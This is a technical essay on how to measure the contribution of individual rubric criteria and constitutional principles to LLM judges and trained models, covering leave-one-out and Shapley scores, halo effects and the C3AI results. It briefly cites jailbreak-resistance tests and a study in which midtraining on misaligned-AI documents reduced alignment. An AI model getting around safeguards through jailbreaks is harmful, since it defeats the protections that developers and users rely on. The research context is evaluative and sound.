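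For the cloud reports, the format made almost no difference. With six hand-written checks, 95.8% of correct reports passed when the checks were a checklist and 97.9% when they were a paragraph. With twelve machine-written checks, 4.2% of correct reports passed in both formats. Many of the machine-written checks required specific content that the task didn't, such as a recommendation to disable anonymous access. It is easy to tell whether a report contains such a recommendation, so there was probably little for a lenient judge to overlook.

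A judge that forgives a single failure when it reads the criteria as a paragraph acts like the rule that tolerates one failed criterion. Under that rule, A and B in the running example are no longer redundant. A developer who computes leave-one-out scores from a checklist and then gives the judge a paragraph could therefore delete a criterion that affects the judge's verdict.

A judge's overall verdict may not follow its own criterion scores either. Feuer and colleagues asked four judges to compare answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, decide how to weight these for the task, and then give an overall verdict. They used a regression to predict the overall verdict from the five scores, and allowed for interactions between pairs of scores. The share of variation that the regression failed to explain was:

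| Judge | Unexplained variation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 45% |
| QwQ-32B | 52–61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 71–91% |

Feuer and colleagues conclude that many judges don't follow the rubric. The figures probably overstate the problem, because the prompt told the judges to choose weights for each task, and a regression with fixed weights can't account for weights that change between tasks. DeepSeek-R1 also failed to return a usable score in about 13 to 17% of cases in the settings behind these figures, and the study counted those as ties. Still, importance scores computed from the five criterion scores would miss part of what determines the overall verdict, and for some judges perhaps most of it.

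### Correlated qualities and halo

Two criteria can receive similar scores because the qualities they describe occur together in the answers. For example, a model that gets the facts right may also explain them clearly. The scores can also be similar because the judge's general impression of the answer affects the score on every criterion, which psychologists call the halo effect.

A simple model shows why the scores alone can't distinguish these causes. Let the score of answer $a$ on criterion $j$ be

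$$s_{aj}=q_{aj}+h_a+e_{aj}$$

where $q_{aj}$ is the answer's real quality on that criterion, $h_a$ is the judge's general impression and $e_{aj}$ is independent error. If the impression is unrelated to the real qualities, then for two criteria $j$ and $k$

$$\mathrm{Cov}(s_j,s_k)=\mathrm{Cov}(q_j,q_k)+\mathrm{Var}(h)$$

Suppose each real quality has variance 1 and the scores have no independent error. If the qualities have a correlation of 0.6 and there is no halo, the scores also have a correlation of 0.6. If the qualities have a correlation of 0.2 and the halo has variance 1, the scores have a correlation of $(0.2+1)/(1+1) = 0.6$.

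The cause of the overlap matters when a developer wants to delete a criterion. If the qualities really occur together in the answers, one criterion can stand in for the other as long as future answers follow the same pattern. If the overlap comes from a halo effect in the judge, it may disappear when the developer changes the judge or has it score each criterion in a separate call. The deleted criterion might then have caught faults that the remaining one misses.

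### Five criteria that behave like one

Feuer and colleagues found rank correlations above 0.93 between most pairs of their five criteria. They call this factor collapse, meaning that the judges can't tell the criteria apart and the scores measure little more than one general quality. If that is right, deleting any one criterion would change little, however it is worded.

The correlations don't establish that the judge reads the criteria together, because they also reflect real differences between the answers. The models that wrote the answers ranged from OPT-125M, a very small model from 2022, to GPT-4. A much weaker model is likely to do worse on nearly every criterion, which produces high correlations even if the judge has no halo effect. The rubric's wording adds to the overlap. It states that short answers typically score higher on both correctness and conciseness, and it includes following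 style instructions under correctness.

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) makes a related objection to another statistic in the study, Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently a set of items gives similar scores. Alpha depends on how much the graded answers differ in quality, so it doesn't describe the judge alone. To learn about the judge itself, researchers need answers with known correct verdicts or several phrasings of the instructions.

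Other judges keep criteria apart about as well as experts do. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) measured how closely scores on four criteria for summaries agreed, on a scale where 1 means identical. The average was 0.34 for Gemma 3, 0.21 for Qwen 3.5 and 0.27 for human experts. However, the judges grouped the criteria differently from the experts. Crowd workers scored the four criteria almost as if they were rating a single one four times.

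### An audit of halo

In an August 2026 audit, *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli tried to separate halo from real quality. Twelve judges scored 977 Portuguese essays on five competencies. Sunkavalli fitted a model that predicts each score from the essay's quality, the judge's severity and the competency's difficulty, then examined the residuals, the differences between actual and predicted scores. If a judge who gives an essay an unexpectedly high score on one competency tends to do the same on the others, the residuals are positively correlated.

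The residual correlation averaged 0.264 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 across judges. The raw correlations were much higher, at 0.48 to 0.79. Sunkavalli warns that raw correlations alone aren't evidence of halo, because they mostly reflect that good writers tend to do well on several competencies. The human scores for the same essays had a raw correlation of 0.64.

The residual figure is only a rough measure of halo. If all twelve judges share an unjustified impression of an essay, the model's estimate of the essay's quality will probably include that impression. This could happen, since Mikhailov and colleagues found that their five best judges agreed with each other more than with human annotators. A student can also be good at grammar and spelling but poor at argument, and a model with one overall quality per essay leaves some of that real difference in the residuals.

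When judges and humans scored the same English essays on the same traits, no judge had more halo than the more affected of the two human raters. This check reversed Sunkavalli's earlier comparison, which had suggested that the judges had at least as much halo as trained human raters. Halo figures from different studies are not comparable, because the same human raters' values were 0.00 to 0.26 when analyzed without the judges and 0.36 to 0.59 when analyzed with them.

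Separate calls seem to reduce halo. When Sunkavalli had six cheaper judges score each competency in its own call, the median residual correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, with decreases for five of the six judges. Some correlation may remain because the judge still reads the whole essay in each call and can form the same impression again.

Separate calls didn't improve agreement with humans in the study by Mikhailov and colleagues, so less halo doesn't necessarily mean better grading. Rao and Callison-Burch used separate calls for their main results, partly to avoid halo, and reached the same main conclusions when the judges read whole rubrics. But a developer who measures overlap with separate calls and then grades with a joint prompt hasn't measured overlap for the judge they actually use.

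### Random verdicts and the Shapley axioms

The Shapley axioms assume that each subset of criteria has one fixed value. A language model can give different verdicts on the same prompt, so $v(S)$ may change between measurements. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) examines how this affects the axioms when the "players" are parts of a prompt.

Efficiency fails first. With only A and B, the Shapley values are

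$$\phi_A=\tfrac12[v(A)-v(\varnothing)]+\tfrac12[v(AB)-v(B)]$$

$$\phi_B=\tfrac12[v(B)-v(\varnothing)]+\tfrac12[v(AB)-v(A)]$$

When we add these, $v(A)$ and $v(B)$ cancel and leave $v(AB)-v(\varnothing)$, but only if each has the same value in both lines. Suppose the judge catches 40 answers with A, with B and with both, except that the second measurement of $v(A)$ gives 38. Then A gets 20 and B gets 21, and the total is 41 although the judge caught 40 with both criteria.

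Naudot and colleagues show that symmetry and the null player rule still hold, but only for measured effects. Two criteria get the same score if they have exactly the same measured effect on every subset, which random verdicts make unlikely even when the criteria have identical wording. A criterion that the judge ignores gets zero only if its measured effect on every subset happens to be zero.

The simplest remedy is caching, which measures each subset once and reuses the result. For ten criteria, this also reduces the number of evaluations from 10,240 to 1,024. The scores then satisfy all three axioms, but only for the stored values. If the stored value of $v(A)$ is 40 and that of $v(B)$ is 38, A gets 21 and B gets 19, even if the two criteria are copies. Caching also hides the randomness from anyone who reads the scores.

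Averaging several measurements of each subset makes the scores steadier, but they still don't add up exactly if the developer draws new samples each time a subset appears in the formula. Storing and reusing the averages would solve both problems, but it would require more evaluations.

Naudot and colleagues also test a sliding window, which calculates Shapley values within a small group of neighboring criteria while all the others stay in the prompt. A window of one is leave-one-out, and a window that covers the whole list gives the ordinary Shapley value. This is much cheaper for long lists but can miss duplicates that are far apart. With a window of two, the running example gives:

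| Order in the list | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The window detects some of the catches A and B share when they are adjacent, but it gives the same result as leave-one-out when C separates them.

In the experiment, a model suggested a diagnosis from a list of symptoms, and each method estimated how much each symptom contributed to the diagnosis. As the number of symptoms changed, cached Shapley values stayed closest to the uncached ones, leave-one-out fluctuated most, and a window of three fell in between. The experiment used uncached Shapley values as the standard, so it tests how well each method approximates them, not whether they are the right measure.

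A table of stored verdicts is a form of caching, so its Shapley scores add up to the total. But random errors can make duplicates look less redundant. Suppose the judge misses 3% of the faults under A and, independently, 3% under B. In about 1.2 of the 40 shared cases, it records a failure under A but not under B. A's leave-one-out score is then about 1.2 instead of 0, while its Shapley value stays close to 20. If the judge reads both criteria in one call, it may make the same mistake on both, which would bring the leave-one-out scores back toward zero.

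Averaging more verdicts reduces this error but doesn't remove halo effects or other biases that recur in every verdict. Sunkavalli found that repeated scoring made judges more consistent but not more accurate. Depending on the judge, 38% to 100% of the variation between repeats came from the temperature setting, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Lowering the temperature may therefore reduce this error with less computation than repeated grading.

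### When the largest removal effect becomes the right answer

Some researchers use removal effects to check whether a model's account of its own behavior is correct. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) presents a benchmark of nine tasks that ask models to predict what they would do. In the component-attribution task, the model chooses the prompt component whose removal would most affect its output. The correct answer is the component with the largest leave-one-out effect in the model's observed behavior.

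An influential instruction may never be the correct choice if another instruction repeats it. Suppose a prompt tells a model twice, in different words, not to recommend doses of medicine, and once to answer in French. Removing either warning changes nothing because the other remains, while removing the language instruction changes the whole answer. The correct answer is therefore the language instruction, and a model that chooses one of the warnings is marked wrong, even if removing both would have much more serious consequences.

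If every important instruction has a duplicate, removing any one of them may have almost no effect, and random variation then decides which one is labeled correct. Zeng and colleagues compare scores with those of a simple predictor that always gives the most common answer. This corrects for tasks where one answer dominates, but not for random labels.

They also use reinforcement learning to improve models' predictions about themselves, rewarding predictions that match the observed behavior. A model trained on component-attribution labels would learn to name instructions that nothing else in the prompt duplicates. This answer is correct, because the question asks only about the effect of removing an instruction. But a developer who takes it to mean the instruction that influenced the model most could overlook a rule because the prompt states it twice. Removing components in pairs would reveal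 the rule's effect, but a prompt with ten components has 45 pairs to test.

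## Constitutions, where a principle's effect shows only after training

A principle in a constitution affects a model through training, so deleting it from a prompt and regrading the same answers does not measure its contribution. Here $v(S)$ is the behavior of a policy trained on the principles in $S$, so every new subset requires another training run.

### The number of training runs

For $n$ principles, leave-one-out takes $n+1$ training runs and exact Shapley values take $2^n$. *Generalization in Neural Networks* (2022) notes the $2^n$ count for the input features of a predictive model. The table gives the counts for 15 and 58 principles, the sizes of the two constitutions that Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used to train models in *C3AI*.

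| Measurement | 15 principles | 58 principles |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 16 | 59 |
| Each principle alone and each one removed | 32 | 118 |
| Leave-one-out plus the removal of every pair | 121 | 1,712 |
| Shapley values from 100 random orders | about 1,400 | about 5,700 |
| Exact Shapley values | 32,768 | about $2.9\times10^{17}$ |

These counts assume one run per subset. Two runs on the same data with different random seeds produce slightly different models, so detecting small effects takes several runs per subset. With five per subset, leave-one-out for 58 principles takes 295 runs. Kyrychenko and colleagues say the computation required makes it hard to know what a single principle does, so they select principles before training.

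### How random draws give weight to repeated ideas

The original method, presented in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), had a set of 16 principles about harmlessness for each of two training stages. The paper describes many of the principles in the first set as quite similar. In the first stage, a model answered a prompt designed to provoke harmful behavior, then critiqued and revised its answer four times, each time under a randomly drawn principle. In the second stage, a judge compared two answers to each of 182,831 prompts, using one randomly drawn principle each time rather than the whole constitution. These comparisons helped train a preference model, whose scores were the reward in reinforcement learning.

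Each principle therefore decided about 11,400 comparisons. Let $q_i(x)$ be the probability that the judge prefers the first answer in pair $x$ under principle $i$. The expected label for that pair is the average

$$\bar q(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}q_i(x)$$

An idea that appears in $k$ of the $n$ principles gets $k/n$ of the weight, although nobody chose that weight. If two of 16 principles express the same idea, that idea accounts for 12.5% of the comparisons. Deleting one of the two lowers its share to 1/15, or 6.7%.

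A duplicate can therefore matter under leave-one-out. Suppose two principles discourage preachy answers and each gives the less preachy answer a probability of 0.9, while the other 14 give it 0.45. The average is 0.506, so the less preachy answer narrowly wins. If either of the two is removed, the average falls to 0.48 and that answer loses.

Repeating an idea across principles has diminishing returns in the revision stage. If four principles are drawn independently for each prompt from a list of 16, an idea stated in one principle comes up at least once for 23% of prompts, compared with 41% for an idea stated in two and 68% for an idea stated in four.

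Bai and colleagues found that the number of principles had no significant effect on the harmlessness scores of revised answers. But they measured this before reinforcement learning, so the extra principles may still have affected the final model. They also report, without figures, that labels from 16 principles made the preference model notably more robust than labels from a single principle.

Some faults appeared only during reinforcement learning. Overtrained models reacted too harshly to harmful prompts or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help. A test on revised answers alone could have missed this benefit.

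Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, also drew one principle per comparison. They thought averaging over all the principles might give better data, but it required too much computation. Averaging would reduce the noise in each label without changing the weight of a repeated idea.

They also tested whether a general principle, doing what is best for humanity, could replace a detailed list. According to Kyrychenko and colleagues' summary, a few general principles produced a relatively harmless assistant, but specific ones gave finer control. General principles can therefore have an effect on their own, yet their leave-one-out importance could still be close to zero when they are used with a detailed list.

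### Repetition in long documents

Counting how often a long constitution mentions an idea doesn't measure the idea's weight, because the text isn't a list of separate principles to sample from. In a constitution that explains its reasoning, as Anthropic's current one does, a value can have its own passage and also help explain other values.

OpenAI publishes a comparable document, the Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, regroups the guidance under five values: following human intent faithfully, limiting harm, being honest and open, supporting human agency, and acting with care. These values overlap. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), facilitating human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose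 and act for themselves. The same idea appears in a passage on interpreting instructions, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), which warns that a model undermines human agency when it privately decides what someone "really" wants. Deleting human agency from the five values would leave that warning in place.

An author may repeat a value on purpose, so that the model learns to apply it in different situations or still learns it if one passage has little effect. A leave-one-out score near zero for each passage would then mean that the repetition is working as intended. Group removal is the better test here too, though someone has to find every sentence that expresses the value and rewrite the text around it.

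In the October revision, OpenAI also retired much of its detailed style guidance. Mowshowitz objects that this included two whole sections, "love humanity" and "be curious", which he doesn't consider matters of style, though he adds that they haven't disappeared entirely. The effect of cutting them probably depends on how much of the same guidance remains under other headings, such as care. Comparing a model trained on the old Spec with one trained on the new wouldn't isolate this effect, because OpenAI changed many other passages at the same time.

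### Cheaper substitutes for training

One substitute is to test how well a subset of principles predicts people's preferences between pairs of answers. In *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues prompted a judge with constitutions of different lengths. In one experiment with GPT-3.5 Turbo, the judge's agreement with the preference data averaged 52% with one principle, 75% with three, 87% with five and 90% with ten. The shrinking gains suggest that later principles overlap with earlier ones, but the results were noisy. With three principles, agreement ranged from 63% to 100%.

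For the random-draw method, the judge evaluates each pair only once under each principle, which takes 17,400 judgments for 58 principles and 300 pairs. The expected label for a pair under any subset of principles is then the average of the stored judgments for those principles, so even sampled Shapley values require only arithmetic. These scores describe the training data exactly, apart from randomness in the judge's choices, but they don't show what a policy would learn from that data.

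Another substitute is to put the principles in the model's prompt and observe its behavior, but training on them can have a different effect. In *Constitutional adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) distilled a constitution into low-rank adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a model, and into steering vectors, which shift its internal activity. These defended against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, better than prompting did when the context was long or the attack was spread over several turns. A prompt-based test could therefore underestimate a principle's effect. However, a developer could train an adapter for each subset of principles with much less compute than training a full model would take.

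An effect measured on an adapter or a partly trained model may not last. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* examines midtraining, an intermediate stage before the final training. Midtraining on documents about misaligned AI made the model less aligned in settings close to those documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. A principle could likewise seem important at one stage and make no difference in the released model.

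Developers can also remove whole clusters of related principles. With six clusters, leave-one-out takes 7 runs and exact Shapley values take 64. The scores then describe clusters instead of individual principles, and they depend on how the developer forms the clusters. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) groups principles with similar meanings, while Kyrychenko and colleagues group those that lead a judge to similar choices.

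### How C3AI selected its principles

Kyrychenko and colleagues started with 495 items from AI research, public proposals and psychological theories of human values. They reduced these to 185 and rewrote each as an instruction that begins "Choose the response that". The set includes 58 principles from an Anthropic constitution.

The judge, Llama-3-8B, used each principle to choose between two answers in 1,800 conversations, making 333,000 choices in total. On average, 57.8% of its choices matched the answer people had preferred. The best principle reached 62.5% and the worst 51.1%, close to chance.

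A separate check suggests that changing the principle often doesn't change the judge's choice. Kyrychenko and colleagues wrote 50 test cases for ten principles. The judge chose the intended answer 90.0% of the time under the matching principle and 77.1% of the time under a principle meant for a different case. They attribute the second figure to many principles applying to more than one case. The judge might also prefer the intended answer when given no principle.

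To look for redundancy, Kyrychenko and colleagues made a table with a row for each conversation and a column for each principle. A cell contains 1 if the judge's choice matched the human choice and 0 if it didn't. They then applied two methods from psychological testing. Unique Variable Analysis identifies columns that are redundant with others. Exploratory Graph Analysis links principles according to the correlations between their columns and sorts the network into groups. Across 500 resampled versions of the data, the typical network had six groups. They kept principles that weren't redundant, stayed in the same group when the data was resampled, and had reasonably strong links to others.

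They used this procedure twice. One run selected 14 of all 185 principles using 1,800 conversations, but they didn't train a model on these. The other selected 15 of the 58 Anthropic principles using a separate set of 300 conversations about harmlessness, and they used these for training. Only two names, Benevolent Intent and Humanity First, appear in both lists.

### Training on 58 principles or 15

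The two trained models started from the same version of Llama-3-8B and used the same 11,230 conversations. One learned from answers chosen under the 58 principles, and the other from answers chosen under the 15.

| Test | Starting model | 58 principles | 15 principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting jailbreaks | 0.447 | 0.580 | 0.679 |
| Exaggerated safety (lower is better) | 0.560 | 0.420 | 0.390 |
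| Resisting misuse | 0.493 | 0.700 | 0.688 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 0.658 | 0.660 | 0.663 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.460 | 0.492 | 0.484 |

Removing the 43 principles as a group did little or no harm on these tests, which is useful evidence that the longer constitution contained more than the tests required. The result is weaker evidence for the selection method, because Kyrychenko and colleagues didn't train a model on 15 randomly chosen principles. They also trained only one model per constitution, so some of the differences may come from the random seed.

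The result doesn't give a score for any of the 43 removed principles. Some may have helped while others did harm, and some may have been unnecessary only because a similar principle remained. Removing them also changed the weights of the remaining principles. Four of the 15 are instructions, in nearly the same words, to choose the answer least likely to offend people from non-Western or less wealthy cultures. If training drew all principles equally often, this theme's share rose from 4/58, or 7%, to 4/15, or 27%. The improvement on jailbreaks could come from the deletions, the new weights or chance.

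The selection dropped principles about privacy, conspiracy theories, and medical, legal and financial advice, none of which is the main subject of these tests. Kyrychenko and colleagues also used a second measure that covers them. For each of the 58 principles, the judge compared a trained model's answers with the starting model's on 300 prompts. When the judge applied the principle about medical advice, the model trained without that principle won 63.3% of comparisons, and the model trained with it won 62.0%. This suggests that the medical principle was dispensable for this measure, though the model trained without it also lacked 42 other principles.

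The judge's sensitivity to wording makes such comparisons hard to interpret. The model trained on 58 principles won 57.7% of comparisons when the judge's principle asked for the answer that was "most harmless, helpful, and honest", but 33.7% when it asked for "the most helpful, honest, and harmless". The judge may give extra weight to whichever quality comes first. Two principles that look like duplicates to a reader can therefore have quite different effects on the training labels.

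Averaged over all 58 principles, the trained models won only about 46% of comparisons with the starting model, although both trained models did better than it on every safety test. Whether training on the principles helped depends on which of these results is used as $v$.

Bell and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on two different constitutions of ten principles each, and also found that the difference between the models depended on the measure. The two models scored 62.4% and 62.1% on MMLU, and 42.3% and 42.7% on BBQ, a test of social bias. But on 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful behavior, researchers classified 11% of one model's answers and 37% of the other's as containing harmful or violent suggestions. If $v$ were the MMLU score, replacing the entire constitution would seem to make no difference, and leave-one-out would probably give every principle a score near zero.

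Bell and colleagues also argue that constitutions are more than the sum of their parts. About 80% of survey participants preferred one constitution to the other, but people who rated the principles individually showed no significant preference. This may reflect an interaction between principles. However, most principles' ratings averaged above 4 out of 5, which left little room for differences.

### A small experiment on two overlapping principles

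A short search found no study that calculates leave-one-out or Shapley scores for individual principles from trained models. The smallest useful experiment would take two overlapping principles, P and Q, and train models on four constitutions: the full list, the list without P, the list without Q, and the list without either. The C3AI setup would suit this because it uses a small model and a modest amount of data. P and Q could be two of the four principles about cultural offense, with the other two left out of every list.

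An experiment that removes a principle should replace it with a neutral instruction, such as "Choose the response that provides the better answer", for the same share of comparisons. Otherwise the remaining principles would gain weight, which could hide the effect of the removal. The value function should measure the behavior that P and Q address, for example by the share of answers about other cultures that reviewers from those cultures find inoffensive.

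The table shows two possible outcomes, with invented scores:

| | P and Q act as backups | P and Q each add weight |
|---|---|---|
| Full list | 60 | 60 |
| Without P | 60 | 55 |
| Without Q | 60 | 55 |
| Without both | 50 | 50 |
| Leave-one-out for P | 0 | 5 |
| Shapley value for P, with the other principles always present | 5 | 5 |
| Interaction of P and Q | −10 | 0 |

The Shapley value is the same in both cases, but leave-one-out and the interaction show whether one principle can replace the other. If removing both principles changes nothing, either the theme has no effect on the trained model or it has an effect the test can't detect.

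If scores vary between training seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points, five runs on each constitution, 20 in all, would give a standard error of about 1.3 points for leave-one-out and 1.8 for the interaction. That is precise enough to detect an interaction of −10 but not one of −2. The five runs on the full list should come first, because they would show whether 2 points is realistic and how many more runs the other constitutions need.

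## What happens when importance scores are used to prune or reweight a rubric

Changing a rubric takes much less work than changing a constitution, because a developer can use stored verdicts to see the effect of many changes without a training run. The published gains and losses from deleting or reweighting criteria are often partly due to something other than the importance scores.

### Deletions by a model without scores

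Many developers ask a language model to review a rubric for ambiguity and gaps. Asgari and colleagues tested this practice on two rubrics for their simulated cloud systems. People wrote one, and a model wrote the other and revised it after seeing labeled reports. Claude models then reviewed each rubric without labels or importance scores, over four rounds in twelve separate chains of revisions.

The hand-written rubric became far too strict. In two chains with Claude Opus, the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97.2% to 5.6% and 11.1%, largely because Opus added requirements such as advice on fixing each weakness. The rubric revised from labels became too lenient. Opus considered one criterion, that the report mention every other real weakness, to be vague and deleted it. Before the change, the rubric caught every report that omitted a weakness the rubric's author hadn't anticipated.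 Afterwards it caught only 25.0% and 8.3% of them.

Across the twelve chains, the models deleted 186 criteria. Of these, 179 had caught at least one flawed report, 78 had caught one that every other criterion missed, and only 2 had any blame for failing a correct report. The models were therefore deleting useful criteria and keeping the ones that failed correct reports.

The figure of 78 describes what the deleted criteria did in the old rubric, not how many catches the revised rubrics lost. Asgari and colleagues counted a criterion as deleted when nothing in the revised rubric had similar wording, even if a new criterion did the same job. In one chain for the storage system, five of the six hand-written criteria had no match after two rounds, but the revised rubric still covered the payroll files, the missing logs and invented exposures. When the chains started from the rubric revised from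 labels, all 60 catches of planted flaws survived, and the only catches lost were of unanticipated omissions.

Opus did no measurable harm to the cloud rubrics when it could only delete or merge criteria. The hand-written rubric shrank from 6.0 to 4.0 criteria per system and the other from 7.9 to 5.8. For the storage system, Opus merged a criterion against invented exposures with one against unsupported claims about attackers. Each caught failures that no other criterion caught, so their leave-one-out scores would have been a reason not to delete either. Merging them is safe under the all-must-pass rule if the judge marks the new criterion as failed whenever it would have marked either old one as failed.

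A judge may apply a long, combined question less consistently. On SummEdits, a dataset of conversation summaries with human labels, the share of consistent summaries that passed fell from 78.4% to 70.6% after two rounds of deleting and merging. The difference is four summaries, too few to rule out chance ($p=0.125$).

### A "Shapley gate" that uses leave-one-out

Asgari and colleagues then tested four gates, which are rules for accepting or rejecting a proposed revision:

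| Gate | Rule |
|---|---|
| Regression | Accept the whole revision only if it loses fewer than two correct passes and fewer than two catches on a labeled sample, and no catch of an unanticipated omission |
| Provenance | Freeze criteria that came from people or labels, and block new criteria that fail more than half of all answers |
| Shapley | Block the deletion of a criterion with a unique catch, the addition of one with any blame, and any rewrite that adds a false fail or loses a unique catch |
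| Combined | Apply the Shapley and provenance rules together |

The Shapley gate protects a criterion from deletion only if that criterion has a unique catch, which means a positive leave-one-out importance. A new criterion has blame above zero whenever it fails at least one correct answer, so a program can apply that rule without dividing any credit. Despite its name, the gate never uses the size of a Shapley value, so the experiment tests leave-one-out as a guide to deletion.

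The Shapley gate worked well against excessive strictness. In the chains that started from the hand-written cloud rubric, 83.3% to 100% of correct reports still passed. But in the chains that started from the other rubric, it caught only 25% to 50% of the unanticipated omissions. Each system had only one report with such an omission, and Asgari and colleagues withheld a report's own label when deciding its verdict. Without that label, the criterion about other weaknesses caught nothing that the other criteria missed, so the gate allowed it to be deleted. When they used every label for the storage system, the gate kept the criterion. They recommend at least two labeled examples of each rare flaw.

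The combined gate kept nine of the ten chains it was tested on within 5 points of their starting quality. Because it freezes the original criteria, it also preserves their gaps. In one chain, the hand-written rubric caught none of the unanticipated omissions before or after revision. Freezing the criteria also makes pruning harder, and in that chain the storage rubric grew from 6 criteria to about 12.

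### What changed in the RAGTruth chain

RAGTruth, a dataset of answers with human-marked hallucinations, seems to provide the clearest evidence against deleting criteria that share credit. Asgari and colleagues started with ten criteria that a model had revised using labels, and Opus then reviewed them in two rounds. Before the review, the rubric passed 71.4% of faithful responses and caught 89.3% of hallucinated ones.

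| What Opus could do | No gate | Shapley gate | Combined gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revise freely | 48.2 / 94.6 | 58.9 / 83.9 | 71.4 / 91.1 |
| Revise, keeping ten criteria | 51.8 / 92.9 | 85.7 / 92.9 | 71.4 / 89.3 |
| Delete or merge | 69.6 / 87.5 | 78.6 / 85.7 | 71.4 / 89.3 |

In the first row, the Shapley gate allowed Opus to delete criteria whose catches were shared, and the pass rate for faithful responses fell from 71.4% to 58.9%. Freezing the ten criteria brought it back to 71.4%. Deleting a criterion from an all-must-pass rubric can't make an answer fail, so the deletions can't explain why the number of faithful responses that passed fell from 40 to 33, although Asgari and colleagues connect the two. The deletions may still explain why catches fell from 50 to 47 out of 56.

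New or rewritten criteria must have caused that fall. In the first round, Opus replaced a criterion that excused slight errors in minor details with one that required every copied name, number and date to be accurate. It also added criteria about certainty, quotations and misleading omissions. The gate checked such changes against only 24 faithful responses, so a stricter criterion could pass the check and still fail other faithful responses. The freeze blocked rewrites as well as deletions, and blocking the rewrites probably caused the recovery.

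The freeze also looks less necessary given the other rows. When Opus had to keep ten criteria, the Shapley gate accepted rewrites that improved on the starting rubric, while the combined gate left the scores unchanged. If we average the two rates in each cell and then the three rows, both gates score about 81%. The combined gate is steadier, but these three chains don't show that it is better on average.

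### Recalculating after each deletion

Asgari and colleagues recalculate their scores between rounds of revision, but not between deletions in the same round. The Shapley gate could therefore approve deleting both A and B from the running example in one round, even though they advise recalculating after every change.

In the four-criterion example, criteria 2, 3 and 4 each look safe to delete because none of them catches a flawed answer that the other criteria miss. But the flawed answer R3 fails only those three, so deleting them all without recalculating the scores after each deletion would let it pass.

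Suppose the developer first deletes criterion 4, which wrongly fails a correct answer. R3 still fails criteria 2 and 3, so the developer can delete either one. The other must then stay because it is the only remaining criterion that catches R3. The final rubric has two criteria and gives the right verdict on all five answers.

Leave-one-out doesn't separate criteria 2 and 3, because both score zero at that point. The Shapley value can break the tie. Once criterion 4 is gone, criterion 2 has a catch credit of 1 and criterion 3 has ½, because criterion 2 also catches R2. Keeping criterion 2 seems wiser, since it has caught more kinds of flawed answer. None of the four gates includes this tie-break.

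### Lowering the weights of correlated criteria

A developer can limit double counting in a weighted-sum rubric by lowering the weights of overlapping criteria instead of deleting them. Recursive Rubric Decomposition (RRD), the method in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, does both. A language model writes criteria after seeing eight sample answers. If more than two of the answers satisfy a criterion, the model breaks it into narrower ones. RRD discards criteria that overlap with others or that favor a weaker model's answers over a stronger model's, and it stops after 15 rejections. The average rubric grows from 7.4 to about 20 criteria, and RRD then calculates their weights.

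The weights come from an upper bound on the chance of choosing the wrong answer from a pair. Let $Y$ be $+1$ if the first answer is better and $-1$ if the second is. Criterion $k$ gives a verdict

$$\widehat Y_k=\mu_k Y+Z_k$$

where $\mu_k$ is its average signal and $Z_k$ is noise with a mean of zero. With weights $w$, the total is

$$\sum_k w_k\widehat Y_k=(w^\top\mu)\,Y+w^\top Z$$

The rubric makes a mistake only if the noise $w^\top Z$ cancels or outweighs the signal $w^\top\mu$. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the noise, so that the noise in the total has variance $w^\top\Sigma w$. If extreme noise is no more likely than under a normal distribution, then for any $\lambda>0$

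$$P(\text{error})\le \exp\left(\tfrac12\lambda^2\,w^\top\Sigma w-\lambda\,w^\top\mu\right)$$

The right side is smallest when $\lambda=w^\top\mu/w^\top\Sigma w$, which gives

$$P(\text{error})\le\exp\left(-\frac{(w^\top\mu)^2}{2\,w^\top\Sigma w}\right)$$

The bound falls as the squared signal grows relative to the variance of the noise. Correlated criteria are less useful because their noise doesn't cancel out. If $m$ equally good criteria have equal weights and every pair has a noise correlation of $\rho$, they are worth

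$$\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent criteria. With $\rho=0.5$, twenty criteria are worth only 1.9 independent ones, and no number of criteria can be worth more than 2.

The weights that minimize the bound are proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. Without labels, a developer doesn't know $\mu$. RRD therefore transforms the verdicts to remove their correlations, a step that statisticians call whitening, and assumes that the signal is then spread evenly. This gives the whitened weights

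$$w\propto\Sigma^{-1/2}\mathbf 1$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a list of ones.

### What whitening can get wrong

Whitening corrects only part of the double counting. Suppose all criteria have the same variance, and $d$ of them have a correlation of $\rho$ with each other and no correlation with the rest of the rubric. Each of the $d$ criteria gets a weight of $1/\sqrt{1+(d-1)\rho}$, compared with 1 for an unrelated criterion. Seven near-copies therefore get a combined weight of about $\sqrt7$, or 2.6. That is much less than 7, but if the copies were as informative as the unrelated criterion, the best combined weight would be close to 1.

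Whitening can also penalize accurate criteria for agreeing with each other. The derivation requires the covariance of the criteria's errors, but RRD estimates covariance from unlabeled scores. Two accurate criteria often agree because both identify the better answer, so their scores can covary even when their errors are independent.

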